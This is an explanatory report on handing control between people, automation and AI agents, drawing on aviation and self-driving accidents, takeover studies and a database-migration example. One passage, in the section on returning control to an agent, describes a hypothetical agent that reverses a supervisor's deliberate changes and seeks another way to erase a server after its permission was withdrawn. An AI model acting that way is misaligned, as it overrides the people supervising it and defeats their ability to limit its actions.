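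4. It removes facts that later events have superseded. Once a patient has received her medicine, the earlier fact that she needs it disappears.
5. It groups the remaining facts by place and person, and a language model turns them into a report.

As an invented example, suppose the supervisor controls the database move from four until six and then hands it back with a short note. The third step would sort the facts like this:

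| Fact | Log | Supervisor's note | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoices table is on the new server | Yes | Yes | Corroborated |
| The connection dropped at 5:10 | Yes | Not mentioned | Log only |
| The auditors arrive at eight | Not recorded | Yes | Note only |
| The orders table is complete | No, copying stopped at 80% | Yes | Conflicting |

The labels show the agent where to look. The agent can settle the conflict by counting the rows in both copies of the orders table, but it can't check the time of the audit in any log, so for that it has to trust the supervisor or ask her again.

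### What the reconciled reports were worth

To test the program, Bishop and colleagues had 13 students play a video game loosely based on the layout of a hospital floor. Each student had ten minutes to look after five patients by fetching medicines and carrying messages between patients and staff. A memory puzzle interrupted them halfway through. Nobody could finish, so every patient still needed something at the end. The students then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. The log recorded movements, pickups, deliveries and the start of each conversation, but not what the characters said.

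The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save the successor. For each patient, the successor needs to know where the patient is, what they need and where to get it. A report that gave an exact location got full credit for the search it saved, and one that narrowed five possible rooms to two got 60% of that credit. The researchers counted false statements separately and gave each a penalty equal to the effort of finding out that kind of fact from scratch.

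The program's reports saved a median of 549 units of search, compared with 159 for the students' own. They also saved significantly more than reports generated from the log alone. A language model also wrote new reports in one step from the log and the student's report. This direct synthesis saved about as much search as the program did, but contained far more misinformation. The combined cost in the table is the search still left to the successor plus three times the misinformation cost, on the assumption that a false statement does more damage than a missing one.

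| Report | Median misinformation cost | Median combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 136 | 1,151 |
| Direct synthesis | 180 | 773 |
| Program, using both sources | 46 | 370 |
| Program, using the log alone | 0 | 275 |

Direct synthesis kept the students' mistakes and added facts that appeared in neither source. The program caught some of those mistakes because the log contradicted them. Most of the remaining errors came from students who had misremembered a name, a place or a detail of a task that the log didn't cover. For instance, if a student wrote that a patient had asked for the red medicine when she had asked for the blue one, the log couldn't show the mistake. The students' accounts of these conversations were the main reason to consult them, and were also the hardest part to check.

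On the combined measure, the reports did better without the students' contributions. Judging from the medians, including a student's account reduced the search left to the successor by about 40 units but added about 46 units of misinformation, so the triple weight on misinformation isn't the only reason. With 13 sessions these figures are rough, but they suggest that unverified statements help only if the successor can tell which ones to double-check. The program's labels contain that information, but the finished reports don't show it. Bishop and colleagues suggest that future versions should.

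The score also undervalues what people wrote because it gives no credit for advice. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports contained advice, such as concentrating on one patient at a time, instead of facts about the current state. The program drops most of this advice. Bishop and colleagues propose a two-part report, with the checked state first and the worker's advice and unverifiable observations in a separate, labelled section. The database supervisor's warning about why last year's move failed would belong in the second part.

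A report that listed everything the program knew saved about as much search as one limited to outstanding needs and how to meet them. The shorter report saved 2.6 units of search per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 1.6 for the longer one.

These benefits are estimates, because no successor resumed a game from one of the reports. A real successor might overlook a correct statement, or spot a false one before acting on it. The comparison was also cleaner than it would be in most workplaces, because the game's log was always right. A real log can be out of date or record that a command succeeded when it didn't. The researchers also deliberately left conversations out of the log, so a person's account may have added more than it would where software records nearly everything.

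### When a stronger model writes the report

The program's advantage over direct synthesis depended on the language model. The main experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Bishop and colleagues repeated two of the comparisons with GPT-5.6-terra, a much stronger model from 2026, and the program no longer had a clear lead. The median combined cost was 203 for direct synthesis and 233 for the program, but the ranges overlap almost completely, so the 30-unit difference doesn't show that direct synthesis is better. With each method, at least half of the reports contained no misinformation. After reading the reports, the researchers concluded that the stronger model was drawing the connections between log and report that the program had supplied for the weaker one.

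The paper's discussion is inconsistent with this result because it still describes whether a stronger model would match the program's low misinformation as untested. It also gives reasons for keeping the separate steps whatever the model can do. People can inspect the list of facts, see each conflict and trace a statement to its source, while direct synthesis settles conflicts without leaving a record. These reasons are sensible where mistakes have serious consequences, but the study didn't measure whether anyone catches more errors this way. The steps may also save money, because GPT-4.1-mini with the program came within about 8 units of the stronger model's direct synthesis on search saved, although the comparison of their misinformation was inconclusive.

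Bishop and colleagues summarize three studies in which hospitals tried AI-written handover notes on real cases. In a 2025 study, emergency-department staff who reviewed AI-written summaries found that the summaries omitted some details and mischaracterized others. A 2024 study compared AI-written emergency notes with physicians' notes and concluded that the AI-written notes could be useful but needed careful safety evaluation before deployment. In 2026, several hospitals in Taiwan reported that nurses spent less time on documentation, with restrictions on the model's instructions and a requirement that a nurse verify every note.

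Those systems wrote about other people's work, usually from a single record. A software agent that hands over its own work also writes the report on it, and can make the same two kinds of mistake. For example, the coding agent that Yan and colleagues describe wrongly reported that a login step was missing. A supervisor who read that claim in a handover report might have added the step a second time.

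An agent's report can therefore be compared with a log in the same way as the student's, provided that the log is recorded by the software around the agent and not by the agent itself. For every step it reports as finished, the agent can cite the log entry or test result that confirms it. The supervisor can then check the steps where an error in the report would do the most harm. In the database move, she would check that the copied tables open and have the right number of rows before letting anyone erase the old server.

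## Making clear who is in control during the switch

People can read a complete report and still be wrong about whether they have taken over. In the database move, the agent might report at seven that the applications are ready to switch, and then send nothing more. The supervisor reads this as a status update and waits for the agent to switch them, while the agent waits for her. Pilots who share a cockpit run the same risk, and aviation authorities teach a set procedure for avoiding it.

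### The exchange of flight controls

Training aircraft have two sets of controls, so the instructor and the student can both fly at once, or each can assume that the other is flying. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, attributes numerous accidents to misunderstandings about who had control. It recommends a spoken exchange. An instructor handing over control says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The circular also recommends that the instructor look to see that the student has the controls.

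An instructor hands the flight controls to a student through an offer, an acceptance, a confirmation and a release. After the offer, the instructor doesn't know whether the student heard it. The student's acceptance shows that they did, and the instructor's confirmation shows the student that the acceptance was heard. The instructor has to keep hold of the controls until the student accepts. The FAA tells students who are returning the controls to keep flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." If the student doesn't hear that reply, both people hold the controls for a moment, which is usually safer than neither holding them.

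The U.S. Navy's *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft* lets either pilot start the exchange and requires the same procedure in every type of aircraft. Pilots must use the word "controls" rather than vaguer words such as "it," presumably because "I've got it" could also refer to a radio call or a view of the runway.

In an emergency there may be no time for an offer of control. The FAA tells instructors to take the controls and calmly announce that they have them. The student then has to let go, but the FAA warns that anxious students can be extremely strong. Saying the words doesn't guarantee that a pilot will let go. In AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, an examiner describes a test in which the applicant's hands and feet crept back until she could feel his inputs again.

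### What goes wrong when a step is missing

Each missing step tends to cause a different failure, in a cockpit or in the database move.

| Missing step | In the cockpit | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | One pilot stops flying without saying so, and the other believes he is still flying | The agent gives up on a table without telling the supervisor |
| Acceptance | One pilot lets go before the other takes hold, so nobody flies | The agent stops work at seven, and the supervisor reads its message at nine |
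| Confirmation | The new pilot hesitates, unsure whether the first has understood | The supervisor holds back because the agent may still be working |
| Release | Both pilots fly and work against each other | The agent and the supervisor both change the orders table |

With automation, the person may also misunderstand what the system is doing. Mode confusion means believing that a system is in a different mode from its real one, or not knowing what the current mode does. It is a common cause of automation surprises, which are actions by the system that its user didn't expect. For example, the supervisor may press "pause" while the agent is deleting files and see "paused" on the screen. If pause mode lets the agent finish its current step, it may still delete another file, which surprises her because she thought pausing would stop it immediately.

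### Lion Air 610: a clear switch without the vital fact

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Java about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. One of its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, was reading about 21 degrees too high. An automatic system called MCAS relied on that sensor alone. The false reading indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS kept adjusting the tail to push the nose down.

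In the five minutes before the pilots exchanged control, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it with a switch that trims the nose up, often holding the switch for five seconds or more. He then asked the first officer to take over, and six seconds later the first officer replied, "I have control."

The reply made clear which pilot was flying but included nothing about the trim. The captain knew, at least by feel, that the nose kept dropping and that long presses on the switch brought it back. The first officer had spent those minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed and talking to controllers, so he knew mainly that the instruments disagreed. Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals and the training.

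Six seconds after the first officer accepted control, the automation trimmed the nose down for eight seconds. He responded by pressing his trim switch for one second. Over the next 45 seconds, his presses failed to keep up with the automation, and the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled back on the control column, eventually with more than 100 pounds of force, and told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to a controller, answered that it was OK. The recording ended a minute after the first officer accepted control.

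The investigators couldn't establish why the captain hadn't mentioned the trim. He may not have realized how much he was using it, may have been too busy, or may have expected the first officer to notice. Lion Air's procedures didn't require him to describe how the aircraft was handling. The investigators judged that his silence contributed to the first officer's difficulty, as did the design of MCAS, the lack of training on it and the first officer's record of handling problems. Nobody can know whether a warning such as "it keeps trimming down, hold the switch" would have saved the flight.

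The crew that had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before already had the vital information. After 12 activations, they stopped MCAS by cutting off the electric trim, then trimmed by hand to Jakarta. Their written report left out the cut-off and the continuous stall warning. The next morning, the two pilots could pass only part of the control over the aircraft between them, because MCAS was still moving the tail. They had never heard of MCAS, so neither could hand it over or take it back.

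### Tempe: a transfer without an offer

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 left the braking to its operator without notifying her. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, and it was travelling at 45 mph (about 20 metres a second).

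The software detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, when the car was about 120 metres away, according to KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018). But it kept reclassifying her. Each time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it treated her as a new object, so it couldn't use her earlier movement to predict her path. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

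At that point the software began a one-second "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had built in to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. According to techyes' *Uber self driving crash death reason ntsb dcouments* (2019), the operator was meant to brake during that second, and if she didn't, the car would sound a warning and start braking gradually. The suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the warning was due 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres from the pedestrian. Volvo's own automatic braking had been switched off to keep its radar from interfering with Uber's sensors.

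Early accounts, including one from KQED, reported that the system was not designed to alert the operator at all. On either description, she got no signal when the software began leaving the braking to her, and she didn't know it had predicted a collision. A video showed her looking down just before the impact, and WNYC reports that police concluded she was watching a television show. She may have been relying on the car to brake, though Uber had designed it to leave that to her. She began steering less than a second before the impact and braked just after it.

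An alert at the start of the suppression would probably have come too late, because few people can look up, understand the situation and brake in 1.2 seconds. If the software had instead braked immediately at 6.5 metres per second squared, the level above which Uber classed braking as an emergency manoeuvre, the car would have slowed from 45 mph to about 21 mph by the time it reached her. Uber later removed the delay, and claims that its revised system would have braked four seconds earlier, soon enough to avoid killing her.

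### Überlingen: two commands at once

In July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects a possible collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

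| Seconds before collision | Event | What somebody didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | The Boeing's copilot hands control to the captain and leaves his seat | The Boeing crew has apparently not noticed the Tupolev |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | The controller doesn't receive the warnings |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend | He doesn't know that TCAS is about to order a climb |
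| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | The controller sees neither instruction |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order and places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right | The Boeing is to its left |
| 13 | The Boeing reports its descent by radio | The controller doesn't hear the report |

The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had put the radar system into a fallback mode. This mode turned off a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, but he didn't realize this, and nothing on the screen indicated it. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes ahead but couldn't reach him by phone. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft.

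The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seven seconds later they received a TCAS instruction to climb. When the copilot, who had no assigned role on that flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction, the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. Their manual didn't make clear which instruction to follow, because it called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction.

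The Boeing's pilots had exchanged control correctly, with an acknowledgement one second later. But the captain then had to fly and use the radio alone. He followed the TCAS instruction promptly but didn't report the descent until 23 seconds after the instruction, when his colleague was back and the frequency was free.

The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, which also told them to descend. Both planes would probably have been safe if their crews had followed the same source. The Boeing had been cruising at 36,000 feet and the collision happened at 34,890, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

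### Which command should win

After Überlingen, aviation adopted fixed precedence, meaning that one source of commands always outranks the other. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS instruction regardless of what the controller says before, during or after it. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the instruction. *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, from FlightGlobal, reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, gave TCAS precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, from the pilot's website Code7700, reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, now agrees that TCAS comes first.

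A fixed rule needs no discussion, and it lets each crew predict what the other will do. It fails when the higher-ranked source is wrong, as happened with MCAS. Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled this while MCAS was operating. MCAS, acting on data from one faulty sensor, therefore overrode the pilot's most natural response. Pilots could still overrule it by cutting off the electric trim, but only if they recognized the problem.

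Giving precedence to whoever has better information avoids some of these errors, but somebody must first work out who that is. In the last 40 seconds over Überlingen, the controller couldn't tell that he was missing anything. The BFU therefore recommended developing a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically. Designers can sometimes build the comparison into the system. The Lion Air aircraft had a second sensor that disagreed with the first by 21 degrees, and a version of MCAS that compared the two could have stayed inactive because they disagreed. However, this would leave the pilots without MCAS when they might need it.

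The remaining option is to stop until somebody settles the conflict, which requires a safe way to stop. The Tupolev had none, and Uber's car covered 20 metres during the second in which its software held back. The database agent can stop more safely. If its supervisor has told it to erase nothing and a colleague has told it to finish everything by morning, it can leave the old server alone while it asks which command stands. It can also keep copying, because both commands allow that. Waiting delays the erasure, and anyone who can issue a contradictory command can force that delay.

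### Stopping an agent partway through an action

Many software agents can halt without immediate danger, but designers have to decide whether halting means pausing or stopping. A paused agent starts no new actions and keeps its plan so that it can continue, while a stopped agent abandons the job. Feng and colleagues report that users of OpenAI's browsing agent Operator can take over from it. When a person takes over, the agent should pause automatically so that the two aren't acting at once. Pausing may not be enough, because a program the agent has already started, such as a copying program on the server, can keep running.

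If an action is under way when control switches, it can be aborted, finished or undone. The right choice depends on the effects of leaving it half-finished.

| Action under way | Sensible response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the orders table | Abort and discard the partial copy | The original is intact and nobody is using the copy |
| Switching 12 applications, with five done | Finish all 12, or switch the five back | Until then, customers' changes go to two databases |
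| Erasing the old server | Abort at once | Whatever remains may still be useful |
| Emailing staff that the move is complete | Abort any unsent emails and send a correction | The agent can't unsend the rest |

Finishing the current step is a dangerous default, since that step may be what the supervisor is trying to prevent. Undoing it can also cause damage. If customers have placed orders through the five switched applications, those orders exist only on the new server, and switching back would hide them. Canale and Soulis could rewind their simulated shop to any earlier moment, but a real shop's customers would still remember a refund. Where possible, an agent should group its changes into a database transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, so that aborting leaves nothing half done.

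The agent also needs to acknowledge the command. If the screen shows "stopping" until the last action ends and then "stopped," the supervisor knows when she can safely start work. The screen should also list anything left half done.

Even after an acknowledgement, a command that the agent sent just before pausing might reach the server a minute later, when the supervisor is already editing the same table. Engineers can keep such commands from taking effect by numbering each period of control. If the agent has been working under number 7, the server moves to number 8 when the supervisor takes over and rejects any command that still carries a 7. This way, the server enforces the release, which the examiner in the aircraft could only request. However, if the supervisor closes her laptop while she holds number 8, nobody can act, so the system also needs a rule for when her control expires and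 what happens then.

### Returning control to the agent

An agent that has not had control for two hours can't just continue from where it stopped, because it may not have seen what the person did. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode" on sensitive sites such as banks or email, in which OpenAI's agents require the user's direct supervision and pause their regular screenshots. Pausing the screenshots protects privacy but leaves a gap in the agent's record of the task.

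Before handing over control, the agent can save the facts its remaining steps depend on, such as table names, row counts and its own permissions. When it regains control, it looks them up again and checks each remaining step against the current state. It should use this comparison to list the changes it reads back to the supervisor, and its first action should be one it can undo.

The list of changes won't explain why the supervisor made them. Suppose she renamed the orders table, deleted 300 duplicate rows and withdrew the agent's permission to erase the old server. A careless agent might treat all three changes as faults. It would copy the orders table again, restore the deleted rows and look for another way to erase the server. Each action would reverse a deliberate decision. An agent that finds a change it didn't make should assume that somebody may have wanted it, and ask before reversing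 it.

Some changes won't appear in any comparison. The supervisor might have promised the auditors access at half past seven, which changes the deadline without changing the database. She might also alter a table just after the agent has checked it. The agent can guard against that by telling the server to carry out its command only if the table hasn't changed since the agent read it.

These precautions are standard engineering or follow from the failures above, but an agent designed to take them may still fail to do so. Feng and colleagues catalogued the controls that agents offer but did not test whether the agents stop cleanly or resume correctly. Researchers could test this directly by interrupting an agent at a random step, having a person change one thing that matters to the plan and one that doesn't, and then returning control to the agent. They could count how often the agent repeats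 finished work, acts on an outdated fact or reverses the person's changes.

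## How well people take over from automation

A supervisor who knows she has control can still make mistakes. In the database move, she could accept control at three in the morning, type a command within a minute and erase the wrong server. Most measurements of how well people take over come from driving, where researchers can put many people through the same handover and count the crashes.

### The standard driving experiment

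Most of these studies concern conditionally automated (Level 3) cars, which do all the driving under certain conditions, for example on a motorway. The driver may look away but has to take over when asked. In a Level 2 car, the automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

Takeover experiments usually take place in a driving simulator. The car drives itself for a few minutes while the participant reads, watches a video or plays a game on a phone. Then the car meets something it can't handle, such as a stationary vehicle in its lane, and issues a takeover request, often a sound and a message on a screen. The researchers set the time budget, the time the person has before the car reaches the problem. They measure the takeover time, from the request to the first deliberate control action. Many researchers count an action as deliberate once the steering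 wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its range. They also record how steadily people steer, how close they come to other vehicles and whether they hit anything.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on handovers of vehicle control in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

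Studies report different takeover times partly because they measure to different moments. Some measure until the driver's hands touch the wheel, others until the driver first steers or brakes on purpose. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) timed two stages in 540 takeovers by 30 drivers. On average, drivers took 3.1 seconds to press a button that switched off the automation and another 3.9 seconds to steer or use a pedal.

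The averages also don't show how long the slowest people take. In Peng and colleagues' study, the second stage took up to 21.2 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so a car designed around the average would give many drivers too little time.

### What makes people faster or slower

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In Peng and colleagues' study, drivers took 2.7 seconds to act after pressing the button if the car in front was braking hard, 3.7 seconds if it was braking moderately and 5.3 seconds if it wasn't braking. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore simply have seen no reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues report that longer time budgets generally produce slower but better takeovers.

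A distracting task matters most when it occupies the driver's hands or eyes. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two meta-analyses in which drivers took over more slowly if they were holding a device or doing something visually demanding, and faster if they had taken over before. They also took over better when there was no traffic around them. Age explained only a small part of the differences between people. Older drivers were slower in some studies and no different in others.

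The evidence on which takeover signals work best is contradictory. According to Schnebelen and colleagues, one meta-analysis found faster takeovers with visual alerts. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) cites research in which beeps produced the fastest reactions, while vibration and ambient light improved awareness. It also reports that most researchers recommend combining several kinds of signal.

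Experiments commonly give drivers a time budget of 7 seconds to take over, but the studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend from 5 to 15 seconds. One study found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h and suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. If the request comes too early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the studies they compare, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. About 70% of the budget was for what the driver does after first touching the controls. This method requires a reliable prediction of the driver's takeover time, which Liang and colleagues consider an open problem.

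### Why a fast reaction is not a good takeover

A driver can take the wheel quickly and still steer into something. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) had 15 people drive a simulated car from the console of a surgical robot, which let the researchers control what participants could see. Participants typed a text message while the car drove itself. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who either stepped into the road or stayed on the pavement.

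Takeover time was not significantly related to collisions, averaging 2.82 seconds in runs with a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs without one. People had only about 0.3 seconds left when they acted. Most collisions were with the kerb, which suggests that people often reacted in time to swerve but swerved badly.

After each run, the researchers also asked people what had caused the alarm and what had been around them. Those who answered better tended to have fewer collisions, but across all runs the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). It was stronger in the third and fourth scenarios, at −0.60 and −0.55. Each of those two results was significant on its own, but neither would be after a standard correction for testing four scenarios. Some questions also measured useful awareness poorly, such as one about the colour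 of the pedestrian's trousers.

Schnebelen and colleagues tested 113 drivers in a harder situation. The car was following another vehicle at 110 km/h while the driver read a text on a side screen. That vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and after three seconds the first entered the driver's blind spot. Drivers could merge between the two cars, slow down and merge behind them, or stop.

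Fifty of the 113 drivers (44%) crashed. Of the other 63, 41 had stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes, which gave them more time to see what was happening. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to mark the vehicles they had noticed on a picture of the road. Drivers who had avoided a crash scored higher, but the crash itself may have affected what people remembered. The researchers also excluded five participants, some of whom had lost control or never responded, so the crash rate leaves out some of the worst takeovers.

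Reacting quickly is still an advantage when the right action is obvious. In Peng and colleagues' study, drivers who acted sooner after pressing the button were less likely to come dangerously close to the car in front. They could see it braking and only needed to brake too. In Schnebelen and colleagues' study, drivers had to know about cars behind them before they could choose a safe action. The same paper cites a study in which a harder distracting task didn't affect how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel but did make their takeovers worse.

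Some warnings come too late for even a fast, aware driver to act on. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two production Level 2 cars on a closed track. Neither car issued a takeover request during the tests. When the cars drifted out of their lane on fast bends, a lane-departure warning came an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand in one car and 0.47 seconds in the other. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean takeover time in the 520 cases. The lane-keeping function also switched off as the warning sounded.

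Li and colleagues based the bend test on a real accident in 2022. A car entering a motorway exit at 111 km/h stopped steering itself 2.4 seconds before it hit the guardrail, without alerting the driver. The driver began to brake and steer 0.75 seconds before the impact. As in the Tempe crash, the person at the wheel didn't know that the automation had left the task to them.

The paper concludes that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over speed control. Both figures are sums; the 4.12 seconds, for example, is the 2.72-second average from the 520 cases plus 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers intervened. Those drivers were experienced, alert and fully briefed, so the totals are not safe minimums for ordinary drivers.

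### How long driving takes to settle

Drivers keep adjusting after their first action. Gruden and colleagues analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator studies with 30 and 28 drivers. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone and got five seconds' notice before a crossing, a complicated junction, a school area or a parking space. The researchers treated a measurement as settled once it no longer differed significantly from its later values. The table shows their results, then two findings they cite from other studies.

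| Measure | When it settled after takeover |
|---|---|
| Braking, and time spent looking away from the road | About 2 seconds |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental effort | About 6 seconds |
| Steering | About 8 seconds |
| Speed | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Heart rate | More than 10 seconds |
| Skin conductance, a sign of stress | Not during the measurements |
| Drivers' own judgement that they were stable | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average in three experiments |
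| Lane keeping | More than 5 minutes for about a quarter of drivers |

Steering took eight seconds to settle, so even a driver who took over at once was still settling when the five seconds' notice ran out. Gruden and colleagues argue that the time budget should cover both reacting and settling. With an average reaction time of 2.7 seconds, that comes to nearly 11 seconds.

The eight-second figure could be too high or too low. It may overstate how long drivers were unsteady, because some of the steering was needed to change lanes or park. But the analysis covered only about the first 12 seconds after each takeover and couldn't detect slower changes. The five-minute finding suggests that some drivers need much longer.

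### What the law requires of the car

The main international rule for conditionally automated cars, UN Regulation 157, came into force in 2021. It first covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting this, but it may start at once if there is a severe fault. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about nine seconds and 160 metres. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake without waiting for the driver.

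Ten seconds is longer than most experiments allow and close to what an average driver needs to react and settle. It is too short for the slowest drivers, who have to rely on the fallback. The 44% crash rate in Schnebelen and colleagues' study should not be used to predict crashes in cars that meet the regulation, because the study's scenario relied on the driver to avoid the obstacle. However, a car that stops in a motorway lane can itself become an obstacle.

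Few carmakers have offered Level 3 driving to the public. Honda introduced it in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz in Germany in 2022 and BMW in Germany in 2024, each on an expensive model.

In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the car must record safety-relevant data. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules do not cover assisted systems and quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM instead reports that they will take effect in about one month.

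These rules also seem to cover some cars that hand over to a person, although press reports describe them as rules for fully autonomous vehicles. A British drafting proposal of April 2026, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow certain systems to transfer control to a "fallback user" when someone such as a police officer gives the car instructions. China is also preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 cars and for Level 4 cars, which can reach a safe state without a driver's help. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that these standards will strengthen requirements for training users.

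### Out of the loop

Even with plenty of time, people may take over badly because they have lost track of the task while the automation was doing it. Researchers call this being out of the loop. Bainbridge had argued that this would happen, and Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*.

In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Their control ranged from doing everything themselves to watching the program decide and act. When the program failed and they had to decide alone, people who had been watching full automation took longer than people who had been working manually. They had perceived the information but understood less of what it meant. Leaving people some part in the decisions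 reduced this loss. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and ranked systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of any of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, or if it takes on later ones, such as selecting and carrying out actions. With more automation, people performed better while the system worked and, less consistently, had a lower workload. They performed worse when the system failed, and their situation awareness was lower. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

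The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. This suggests that people keep better track of the situation when they still have to choose what to do. The analysis combined the statistical significance of the results, so it shows the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) varied the degree of automation in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator with professional operators. The predicted trade-offs did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that findings from simpler laboratory tasks may not apply to complex workplaces, and that designers of those workplaces shouldn't rely on them.

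Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness inappropriately. It may also have had too few participants to detect the effect. The operators' own ratings partly supported the prediction.

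These are good reasons not to treat the nuclear experiment as a refutation. They explain why it might have missed an effect, but they don't show that the effect occurs among trained crews at work. Experienced operators know the plant well, have procedures for failures and work with colleagues, any of which could protect them from it. The trade-off is therefore better established for laboratory tasks than for professional work.

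### Losing skill, or never gaining it

A person can lose awareness of a situation within minutes and regain it by studying the situation. Lost skill takes longer to rebuild and may go unnoticed until the automation is unavailable.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among doctors. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

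Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the study can't establish that the doctors had lost skill. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, and something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did about 1,380 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the rate before AI was introduced. Lost skill alone could explain this only if the loss arose within three months and the AI made up for only part of it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have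 lowered the rates both with and without AI.

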